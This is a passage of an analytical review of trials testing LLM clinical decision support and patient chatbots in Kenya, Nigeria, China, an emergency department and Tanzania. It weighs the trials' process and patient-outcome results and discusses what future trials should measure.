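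Because both plans concern the same patient, differences between clinics, workers and patients cancel out. In the Kenyan trial, adjusting for such differences reversed the direction of the main result. But in the Nigerian study, no patient received care based on either plan, so it can't show an effect on recovery. The workers also reviewed their own plans when revising them and may have fixed some mistakes without the LLM's help, which would make the tool look more effective than it was.

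A software error put the unassisted plan first for every patient until February 25. Abaluck and colleagues discarded the physicians' ratings from that period, which left 491 of the 660 patients. Most of the rating analyses included 450 patients.

### What the on-site physicians saw

The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. The physicians saw little improvement from these changes.

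| Problem found by the on-site physician | Plans without the LLM | Change with the LLM (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing diagnosis | 42.6% | 0.0 |
| Wrong or unnecessary diagnosis | 18.6% | +0.2 |
| Missing medicine | 38.3% | −2.5 |
| Wrong or unnecessary medicine | 20.8% | +0.4 |
| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | −2.2 |
| Any error | 64.2% | −0.9 |

Missing medicines and missing instructions became slightly less common, while tests that the physicians thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. All three changes are statistically significant.

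The Kano study should have detected an improvement as large as the one in the quality-improvement study at Penda, even though the two studies used different rating forms. At Penda, errors in diagnosis fell by about 6 points and errors in treatment by about 7. In Kano, the 95% confidence interval for plans with any error runs from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of 2, and the interval for missing diagnoses is narrower. The Kano intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because the analysis allows for clustering by patient but not by health worker or physician, and only six physicians supplied these ratings.

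The physicians correctly guessed which plan was assisted somewhat more often than chance would predict, and they tended to favor whichever plan they believed was assisted. Adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

They also estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose if the worker's plan replaced their own. The average loss was 1,018 hours, or about 42 days. It was about 6 days lower with the LLM, but the interval runs from 35 days lower to 23 days higher. The share of plans with a severe expected loss fell from 2.9% to 2.0%, a net change of about four patients. (The paper gives the drop as 1.1 percentage points in its text and 0.9 in its table.) Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come mostly from the few visits where a large mistake is possible. The evidence for this is weak, but if they are right, a tool could be worth having even though most plans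 look no better with it.

### What the academic physicians saw

Three physicians with postgraduate training in family and community medicine, all from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano, reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients. Two of them independently rated each pair of plans without knowing which was which. The table compares their ratings with those of the on-site physicians for the same 59 patients.

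| Effect of the LLM, in percentage points (95% interval) | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 (−24 to −7) | −3.6 (−13 to +6) |
| Plans risking short-term harm | −12.5 (−21 to −4) | −5.0 (−17 to +7) |
| Plans risking long-term harm | −8.4 (−13 to −3) | −6.5 (−14 to +1) |
| Assisted plan judged less harmful, minus the reverse | +25.4 (+12 to +38) | −7.1 (−30 to +16) |

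The academic and on-site physicians disagreed less than the paper's summary implies. Their estimates for long-term harm are close, and the on-site physicians' intervals are wide because each patient had only one on-site rating. The clearest difference is in the last row, where the academic physicians more often thought the assisted plan would do less harm, while the on-site physicians slightly more often thought it would do more.

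The choice of patients makes this contrast more striking. Abaluck and colleagues picked cases in which the on-site physician had given the unassisted plan a very bad rating, or had rated the two plans very differently. Some very bad ratings are due to chance, so the second plan for such a patient will tend to look better even if nothing has improved. This selection biased the on-site ratings toward the LLM, but they still did not clearly favor it.

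Much of the disagreement was over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted workers to address it, and the academic physicians valued this more than the on-site physicians did. The academics had longer training and may have had a better sense of the future risk. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that someone who came in with a fever would take blood pressure pills for years. The study did not track what happened to the patients, so it could not determine which group was right.

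Penda's raters were in much the same position as the academic physicians but had less information, because the academics could read a second physician's note on the same patient and the results of the extra tests.

### What the laboratory found

Test results don't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. The next table shows the share of patients each clinician ordered a test for, and the share who had the condition but whom the clinician didn't order a test for.

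| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with symptoms and a positive test | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |
| Tested by the worker, without and with the LLM | 54.4%, 50.4% | 7.6%, 11.6% | 9.1%, 14.5% |
| Tested by the physician | 24.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Missed by the worker, without and with the LLM | 0.3%, 0.5% | 3.7%, 3.4% | 10.0%, 9.8% |
| Missed by the physician | 1.0% | 3.4% | 10.0% |

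The LLM slightly reduced unnecessary malaria testing. It was the dry season, when malaria is rare, but the workers still wanted to test more than half of their patients. After the LLM's comments, they dropped 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that case, the LLM had advised confirming a positive test before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

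For the other two conditions, the LLM led to more tests but hardly any more diagnoses. Workers added 27 anemia tests and one was positive, a lower rate than among all the patients screened. Abaluck and colleagues see this as a sign of poor diagnostic accuracy, but 27 patients chosen at random would have one positive or none about one time in five. Workers added 15 tests for urinary tract infection, also with one positive. At 50 cents a test, finding that infection cost $7.50, which may well be worth it.

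Better testing would matter most if it led to better treatment. For these three conditions, the workers planned the wrong treatment, or wrongly planned none, in 7.4% of cases. The LLM lowered this rate by 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. There was less room for improvement than in an ordinary clinic because the workers knew researchers were watching, had no patients pressing them for drugs, and usually made treatment conditional on a positive test.

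The table also shows that the on-site physicians are an imperfect standard. They ordered no test for about nine in ten patients with anemia, four in five with a urinary tract infection, and more than a third of the few with malaria. A plan that differs from the physician's can therefore be better. This makes the physicians' assessment of the LLM less reliable, but isn't enough to reject it, since the laboratory results show no clear benefit either.

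### Which advice the workers followed

The LLM recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5, to classify each change by whether it would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would have done so, 35% would have moved the plan further away, and the direction of the rest was unclear. Recommendations about laboratory tests were the worst, with more than half moving the plan further from the physician's.

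Workers followed 37% of the recommendations that pointed toward the physician's plan and 34% of those that pointed away from it, so they barely distinguished between the two. Penda's officers did somewhat better in the Kenyan trial, following safe alerts more often than unsafe ones. But an unsafe alert is probably easier to recognize than a recommendation that a physician merely wouldn't have made.

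Incomplete notes explain only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the LLM the physician's record of the symptoms and examination in place of the worker's, its recommendations about tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that departed from the physician's plan.

The workers reported that the LLM had helped them give better care in 95% of visits, and they reported an error in only 0.5%. Yet 10 of the 18 who answered an exit question agreed that it sometimes made errors. Workers had to write an explanation to report an error during a visit, which may be why so few did. As at Penda, clinicians' approval was a poor guide to whether their decisions had improved.

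In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such support is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That conclusion is reasonable for this tool, but broad for a study of two clinics, 21 workers and one small model.

### Chatbots that question the patient

Two trials in China, which share several researchers, tested a different idea. Instead of advising the clinician, an LLM talked to the patient.

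*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of PreA, a chatbot built on a small version of GPT-4o. Many Chinese patients see a hospital specialist without first seeing a primary care doctor. PreA takes their history, suggests diagnoses and tests, and writes a referral report for the specialist. The researchers randomly assigned patients at two hospitals to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

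Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes without it, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists spent slightly longer reading PreA's reports, which reduced their time saving to about 65 seconds per patient. Patients saved no time, since they had spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, but they found it easier to communicate with the specialist, rating this 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44 in the control group. Staff help made no significant difference to any of these results.

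Specialists rated the referral report's value for coordinating care at 3.69 with PreA and 1.73 without it. This is the largest difference in the trial but the least informative, because the control group's report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have scored higher. A later comparison, in which experts preferred PreA's reports to the specialists' own notes, has a similar flaw because it included cases where the specialist had written nothing.

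Tao and colleagues also checked whether the reports had changed specialists' decisions, and found no detectable difference in the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. As they say, this is reassuring because it suggests that specialists did not simply copy the chatbot. But it also means that PreA saved time without visibly improving decisions, roughly the reverse of the Kenyan result. The researchers did not report whether patients recovered better.

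Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tested P&P Care, a chatbot for people at home in 11 Chinese provinces. Patients, caregivers and community health workers helped design it. All 2,113 participants used the chatbot, and about half were randomly assigned to watch short videos first on how to talk to it, so the trial tested the videos rather than the chatbot. The researchers had wanted a comparison group receiving ordinary care, but there were too few primary care doctors, and those they approached were reluctant to have their consultations recorded.

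Raters who read the conversations scored participants' awareness of their own health needs at 2.95 out of 5 with the videos and 2.34 without. Participants who watched the videos also wrote about 22% more, which gave the raters more to credit. Neither group reached 3.5, the minimum score the team had aimed for during development. The videos helped people over 40 more than younger people, but were less helpful in rural areas, where doctors are scarcest.

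Li and colleagues report that all of the chatbot's replies were safe and free of hallucinations. That would be remarkable for a small model, since doctors found hallucinations even in the full GPT-4o's replies at Penda. It is more likely that the replies were checked less strictly.

### An emergency department where use declined

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), a pilot published in Nature Medicine, tested a tool called SHAKED in a hospital emergency department. Yesil (2026) summarizes its results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. Over four weeks, 1,138 patients came through two parallel units, one with the tool and one without. Reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations were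 9.4 minutes faster with the tool, but chance could explain this (P = 0.077).

Meanwhile, physicians' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30%. With each additional hour on shift, the odds that a physician would open it fell by 28%. At that rate, a physician with a 68% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 13% chance eight hours later.

Fatigue can explain only the drop in use within a shift, though Yesil blames it for the whole decline. Physicians are as tired at the end of a shift in the first week as in the fourth. The decline from week to week suggests that the novelty wore off, or that physicians decided the tool was worth opening only for certain cases. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

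By contrast, use of Penda's first version, which also ran only when clicked, rose over eight months. Penda had time to train and encourage its officers, and a clinical officer with no senior colleague nearby may have more reason to ask for advice than a hospital physician.

SHAKED's developers have described much better results. In July 2026, Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reported their claim that the system had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour at Rambam, a hospital in Haifa, Israel. The pilot's average covers all patients, including those who went home, so both figures could be right. But the pilot's result deserves more weight because the pilot had a comparison group. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025) describes a study of LLM decision support at the same hospital, with a target of 20,000 patients and length of stay as its main outcome. The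 study is observational, so it does not randomize which patients' physicians see the advice.

### What rule-based tools achieved

An older kind of tool has changed prescribing far more than any of these. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (2024), by Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, reports the DYNAMIC trial, which randomized 40 health facilities in Tanzania. Half received a few rapid tests and a tablet-based algorithm that led health workers step by step through a sick child's assessment. Workers prescribed antibiotics in 23% of visits at those facilities, compared with 70% at the others. Clinical failure by day 7 was about as common in both groups (relative risk 0.97, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.10).

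AI Consult did not significantly improve antibiotic decisions for patients with a fever. One likely reason for the difference is that the Tanzanian algorithm guided the worker toward a decision, while AI Consult comments on a decision already made. The rapid tests also gave workers a reason to withhold antibiotics and a result they could show parents.

DYNAMIC's test of patients' health was also easier to pass. The trial only had to show that children were no worse off with fewer antibiotics, so equal recovery counted as a success, whereas it looked disappointing in the Kenyan trial, which was meant to show that patients did better.

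### Studies under way

Two projects in African primary care plan to look at what happens to patients, though neither is a repeat of the Kenyan trial.

*Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, a study protocol, describes a planned comparison in Rwanda between community health workers' decisions about whom to refer and an LLM's decisions for the same patients. A panel of general practitioners will judge both sets of decisions from a transcript of the visit, then again after learning how the patient was doing after 5 or 14 days. The second judgment could reveal referrals that seemed unnecessary from the transcript but proved right. Because the study is observational, it can show whose decisions were better but not whether giving workers the LLM makes patients healthier.

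In Nigeria, PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) describes a voice assistant that community health extension workers could consult when no physician is available. The study will examine the workers' decisions and patients' safety, and PATH hopes the assistant will improve patient outcomes and reduce unnecessary referrals. In Kano, the LLM's written advice did little to improve the plans of the same kind of health workers.

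A third study, which Syfrah lists without linking it to Africa, began in June 2026 and is due to enroll 6,800 adults who have high blood pressure together with diabetes or abnormal blood fats. It will compare LLM-supported care with conventional care by how well patients' conditions are controlled. This outcome avoids the problem of treatment failure being rare, because blood pressure can be measured in every patient. If half of patients normally have their condition under control, detecting a rise to 55% would take about 3,100 patients before any allowance for clustering or losses, far fewer than detecting a modest drop in treatment failures.

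### The completed studies side by side

Only the Kenyan and Tanzanian trials followed patients to see whether they recovered.

| Study and setting | Comparison | Process result | Patient result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues, 16 clinics in Kenya | Clinical officers with and without automatic LLM checks | Better-rated notes, diagnoses and treatment plans | No significant change in treatment failure within 14 days |
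| Abaluck and colleagues, two clinics in Nigeria | Each worker's plan before and after LLM advice | Better according to academic physicians; little change according to on-site physicians and laboratory tests | Not measured; physicians treated all patients |
| Tao and colleagues, two hospitals in China | Patients with and without a chatbot interview before seeing a specialist | Consultations 28.7% shorter; no detectable change in decisions | Easier communication; recovery not reported |
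| Li and colleagues, communities in 11 Chinese provinces | Chatbot with and without instructional videos | Longer conversations, better rated | Higher health awareness (2.95 and 2.34); recovery not reported |
| *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, one emergency department | Two units, one with the tool | Use fell from 68% to 30% in four weeks | Same length of stay; no adverse events found |
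| Tan and colleagues, 40 facilities in Tanzania | Facilities with and without a rule-based algorithm and rapid tests | Antibiotics in 23% of visits, compared with 70% | Recovery by day 7 no worse |

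## Why better notes may not have changed outcomes

AI Consult can prevent a treatment failure only if four things happen in order. The tool has to find a real problem in what the officer typed, and the officer has to act on the warning. That action then has to change the patient's care as well as the record of it. Finally, the change in care has to improve the patient's outcome within 14 days. Some of the benefit is lost at each step, so a tool can do well at the early steps and still have very little measurable effect on treatment failures.

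Agweyu and colleagues expect improvements in the process of care to improve patient outcomes eventually, citing theories of change that go back to Avedis Donabedian's 1966 essay on evaluating the quality of medical care. How much outcomes should improve within two weeks can be calculated.

### The chain in numbers

Neither the trial nor the quality-improvement study measured every step, so the table combines them. It follows 1,000 patients whose officers have the tool.

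| Step | Patients | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| At least one first check comes back red | 350 | End of the quality-improvement study |
| The officer at least partly follows sound advice | 250 | The trial's review of red alerts, assuming one alert per visit |
| The visit avoids a treatment error | 72 | Quality-improvement study |
| The patient avoids a treatment failure | 5 | The trial's adjusted estimate |

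On these figures, the tool prevents about 7 treatment errors and 0.5 treatment failures per 100 visits, so preventing about 14 errors prevents one failure. In Penda's follow-up calls for the earlier study, the share of patients not feeling better differed by the same 0.5 per 100, though chance could explain that difference too.

The ratio is uncertain because the trial's credible interval, from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, is consistent with anything from one in six averted errors preventing a failure to none doing so. It also depends on the assumption that the trial's officers avoided as many errors as officers did during Penda's coaching campaign. Korom and colleagues found only 4.3% fewer treatment errors before the campaign, or roughly 24 fewer per 1,000 visits. If the trial's officers did no better, one averted error in five would have to prevent a failure. The ratio is also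 accurate only if the notes are a true record of care and the whole benefit came from better treatment, though some of it could have come from a timely referral or a clearer warning about when to return.

The low failure rate also limits how often errors could have led to treatment failure. Officers without the tool made a treatment error in about 57% of visits, while treatment failed for 2% of the trial's control patients. Even if errors caused all of those failures, only one error in 28 led to a failure. The errors that AI Consult averted would therefore have to be at least twice as dangerous as the average error for one in 14 of them to have otherwise led to a failure.

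That is possible, because red alerts are meant for serious risks. But the physicians who rated notes in the earlier study also rated each case as low, medium or high acuity, and Korom and colleagues saw no obvious trend in the tool's effect across these levels.

The next table shows what the chain predicts under different assumptions, starting from 20 failures per 1,000 patients.

| Assumption | Treatment errors averted per 1,000 | Failures averted per 1,000 | Reduction in failures |
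|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cause every failure | 72 | 2.5 | 13% |
| Errors cause half of failures | 72 | 1.3 | 6% |
| Errors cause every failure, but the tool works only as well as before the coaching | 24 | 0.9 | 4% |
| Errors cause every failure, and the averted ones are twice as risky as average | 72 | 5.1 | 25% |

Only the last row comes near the trial's estimate of 23%. The first row is already generous, since some patients get worse even after care without errors. The trial had only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting a 13% reduction, so a nonsignificant result was likely even if AI Consult worked as well as it had in the earlier study.

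### Patients who recover anyway

Quick natural recovery is the best-supported explanation for the result. Alastair Denniston points out in the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's announcement that much of primary care deals with common conditions that clear up on their own, so better reasoning may change outcomes very little. The trial's patients fit that description. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and 45% had a problem with the ears, nose, throat, teeth or eyes (many had more than one diagnosis). In the quality-improvement study, about 96% of the control patients whom Penda reached felt better eight days after the visit, although physicians faulted more than half of the treatments.

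Children in the two groups of the DYNAMIC trial in Tanzania also recovered about equally often, even though antibiotic prescribing differed far more between those groups than any treatment did at Penda. But that trial was mostly about withholding drugs that children did not need. AI Consult also prompts officers to add missing treatments, which could matter more to a sick patient.

This explanation would look weaker if the tool also made no difference to patients who need treatment to recover, such as those with pneumonia or a kidney infection. The closest comparison in the trial covers the 1,098 patients with high blood pressure, diabetes or malnutrition. At the average rate, only about 23 of them would have had a treatment failure, which is too few to tell whether the tool helped.

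### Advice that went unused

Officers often set the tool's advice aside, and they received no extra incentive to use it. Agweyu and colleagues accept that this may have weakened the tool's effect. Officers followed most of the alerts that gave sound advice only in part, so the size of any loss depends on how much a partial response helped.

Officers gave at least a partial response to 78% of the sound red alerts that the panel reviewed. If a partial response brings the full benefit, perfect compliance would raise the estimated reduction in failures from 23% to about 29%, still below the reduction of about 38% that the trial could reliably detect. If a partial response brings half the benefit, perfect compliance would raise the estimate to about 47%, and the trial would probably have detected a reduction that large.

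A trial could test whether unused advice is the main problem by giving every officer the tool and randomly choosing which ones get the coaching. If coached officers cleared more alerts but their patients did no better, unused advice could not be the main problem. Comparing responsive officers with unresponsive ones would not settle the question, because careful officers may respond to more alerts and also have healthier patients for other reasons.

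### Good care to begin with

Agweyu and colleagues think the tool had less to improve because Penda already audited its officers and gave them feedback. This is only half convincing, since officers in the trial's control group still got fewer than half of their antibiotic decisions right for patients with a fever. There was much less room to improve outcomes than decisions, because only 2% of treatments failed.

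An effect would be easier to detect in a clinic where 4% of treatments fail. The same 23% reduction would avert about nine failures per 1,000 patients there, and a trial would need about 21,000 patients instead of 43,000. But weaker care at the start does not guarantee a larger gain. Abaluck and colleagues found that on-site physicians judged Nigerian health workers' plans to be barely better after advice from an LLM, even though the unassisted plans left plenty of room for improvement.

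### What control officers may have learned

If control officers had learned from the tool, either through colleagues or by using it earlier, the trial would understate its effect. One officer in the quality-improvement study noticed a "ripple effect" on colleagues without the tool. But if officers had been passing on what they learned, silent red alerts should have become less common in that study's control group. They did not, which suggests there was little spillover.

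Earlier use of AI Consult is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because the control group may have included officers who had just lost access to it. But if this bias hid a sixth of the benefit, as assumed earlier, the true reduction would be only about 28% instead of 23%.

### Benefits that take longer than two weeks

The trial could have missed benefits like the one to Vyonne Njeri's patient with the heart defect. Njeri told NPR that without the alert, "that child would have just gone home". He is now on medication and may need surgery. A baby sent home with the same defect might have had no obvious trouble for the next 14 days, in which case his visit would have counted as a success.

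For the chronic diseases that the trial did follow, tracking patients for a year would be unlikely to reveal a large benefit. Blood pressure treatment can only help patients who start it, and officers with the tool diagnosed and treated fewer new cases of high blood pressure than officers without it. Chance could explain that difference, but the interval for new diagnoses includes an increase of at most 8% in the odds.

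Longer follow-up could still matter for problems that the trial did not count separately, such as anemia. Heart defects are too rare to be noticeable in the trial's totals. Officers recorded some kind of cardiovascular diagnosis for 5.3% of patients with the tool and 5.2% without it.

### Better notes, much the same care

The notes may also have improved without care improving. Reviewers rated the records more highly, but officers with the tool did not clearly do better on the specific actions the trial counted. The Nigerian study found a similar gap between the assessments of physicians who read the records and those of physicians who examined the patients.

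Software can improve a note without changing the care the patient receives. To support their findings on process, Agweyu and colleagues cite a Japanese pilot trial in which an LLM helped write the notes, and the notes improved in every respect the researchers rated. That trial is equally a reason to interpret the findings cautiously. If half of the 72 averted errors at Penda were only gaps in the writing, the predicted reduction in treatment failures drops from 13% to about 6%.

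This account can't fully explain the result, because at least some alerts changed what officers did, and spending on antibiotics fell slightly. But it is compatible with natural recovery as another explanation. A modest change in care for patients who mostly get well anyway would produce almost exactly what the trial found.

### No effect at all

AI Consult probably makes a difference to some patients, but its benefits and harms could cancel out if green ticks falsely reassure officers about as often as red alerts prevent harm to a patient.

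The trial's results barely distinguish between no effect and the small effect that the chain predicts. The adjusted result is about two and a half times as likely under a 13% reduction as under no reduction, but the raw counts are about twice as likely under no reduction. Neither is strong evidence, so someone with a firm prior opinion either way would have little reason to change it.

### Would a stronger model have changed the result?

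GPT-4o was old by the time the trial appeared, so Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark". Much stronger systems now exist. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. General physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The comparison did not include the specialists or teams who would normally handle cases like those from the journal.

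Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that a large part of the gain in Microsoft's diagnostic system came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A newer model would probably reason better than GPT-4o about a Penda patient too. But Microsoft's simulation did not establish what happens to patients, as EconoTimes notes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has arranged a study of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

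A stronger model would help most at the first step of the chain, by finding problems that GPT-4o missed. The error rates and confidence intervals that Korom and colleagues published for each color suggest that about 28% of the diagnostic errors were in visits where the diagnosis ended green, but only about 11% of the treatment errors were in visits where the treatment ended green. In the rest, GPT-4o had raised some concern, though not always about the right problem, and officers in the control group never saw those concerns.

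Officers might also pay more attention to a better model if it raised fewer marginal points and gave red alerts for important problems that had received only yellow bells. The model would also have to be fast, since Penda chose GPT-4o partly because slower models answered too late to be useful.

The later steps depend much less on the model. It cannot make a patient buy the medicine or stop wanting an antibiotic, and it does not change how quickly a cold clears up. Agweyu and colleagues argue that the clinic controls only part of the outcome, citing research on living conditions and on how often patients take their medicines.

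AI Consult also receives only what the officer chose to ask and type in, so it cannot help when the crucial detail is missing. The comparison with MAI-DxO is most misleading here, because MAI-DxO chooses its own questions and gets answers. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician quoted by NPR, suggests that AI could draft the notes or talk to patients directly. Korom and colleagues mention tools that work by voice. Either would give the model more information, but it would be a different product from the one in the trial.

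To cut treatment failures by 38%, AI Consult would have had to avert at least 22 treatment errors per 100 visits, even if errors caused every failure. That is three times as many as in the quality-improvement study. A newer model might well earn higher ratings for the notes, but it probably would not have turned a trial of this size into a clear success.

### What should the next trial measure?

Agweyu and colleagues do not settle which outcome to measure when testing a general-purpose tool in a field as broad as primary care. Each of the usual choices has a serious drawback.

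Process measures, such as ratings of notes, are the most practical because every visit produces something to rate, whatever the complaint. They also measure what the tool directly tries to change, and in the trial 2,000 notes were enough to show a clear difference. But a note can score well because it is well written, or merely because the clinician followed the tool's instructions. Patients' reports can also mislead. In the quality-improvement study, patients who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere.

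A disease-specific outcome, such as blood pressure after six months, is hard to dispute, and every patient with the disease contributes a measurement. But each disease is a small part of primary care. Detecting a rise in blood pressure control from 50% to 55% takes about 3,100 patients with hypertension. Officers in the Kenyan trial newly diagnosed hypertension in about 5% of adults, so a study would have to follow some 60,000 adults to find that many new cases. The result would not show whether the tool helps children with pneumonia. A developer could also improve the result by adding a paragraph on blood pressure to the prompt, but this would produce more alerts and perhaps reduce attention to everything else.

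A very large trial could settle whether the tool prevents hospitalization and death, outcomes that matter to everyone and need little interpretation. Enrolling 100,000 patients would take only about three months of visits at Penda, but follow-up would be difficult. The AI Consult trial reached nearly everyone by calling repeatedly, while Penda's routine calls reached about 40%, so a trial this large would need hospital and death records linked to clinic visits. It would also need officers from many more clinics.

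Hospitalization is also a flawed measure because a good tool may lead to more of it. If the boy with the heart defect had been in the trial and had surgery within 14 days, his operation would have counted as a serious adverse event in the AI Consult group. A trial could avoid this by counting only admissions that earlier or better care might have prevented, but it would again depend on a panel's judgment.

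None of these outcomes measures access to care, the benefit Chen finds most exciting. If AI let an officer see seven patients an hour instead of five, the gain would go to people who would otherwise have had no visit, and failure rates per patient would not reflect it.

A fairer main outcome might be the share of visits with a serious error, meaning one that could plausibly cause severe harm. This would cover every disease without giving a forgotten temperature the same weight as a missed case of meningitis. In the 2024 record review, doctors judged the possible harm to be severe or life-threatening in 9% of officers' first notes, more than four times the rate of treatment failure in the trial. Under the trial's planning assumptions, detecting a 25% reduction from 9% would take about 7,200 patients, fewer than the trial enrolled.

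The 9% may be too high for ordinary visits, because it comes from visits where officers had asked for advice. Reviewers would also have to judge thousands of visits and agree with each other more than Penda's raters did. Above all, they could not rely on the notes alone. A second clinician could examine a random tenth of the patients, about 720 people, without knowing which officers had the tool. If the notes improved but the findings of the second examination did not, the researchers would know that the tool had mainly improved the writing.
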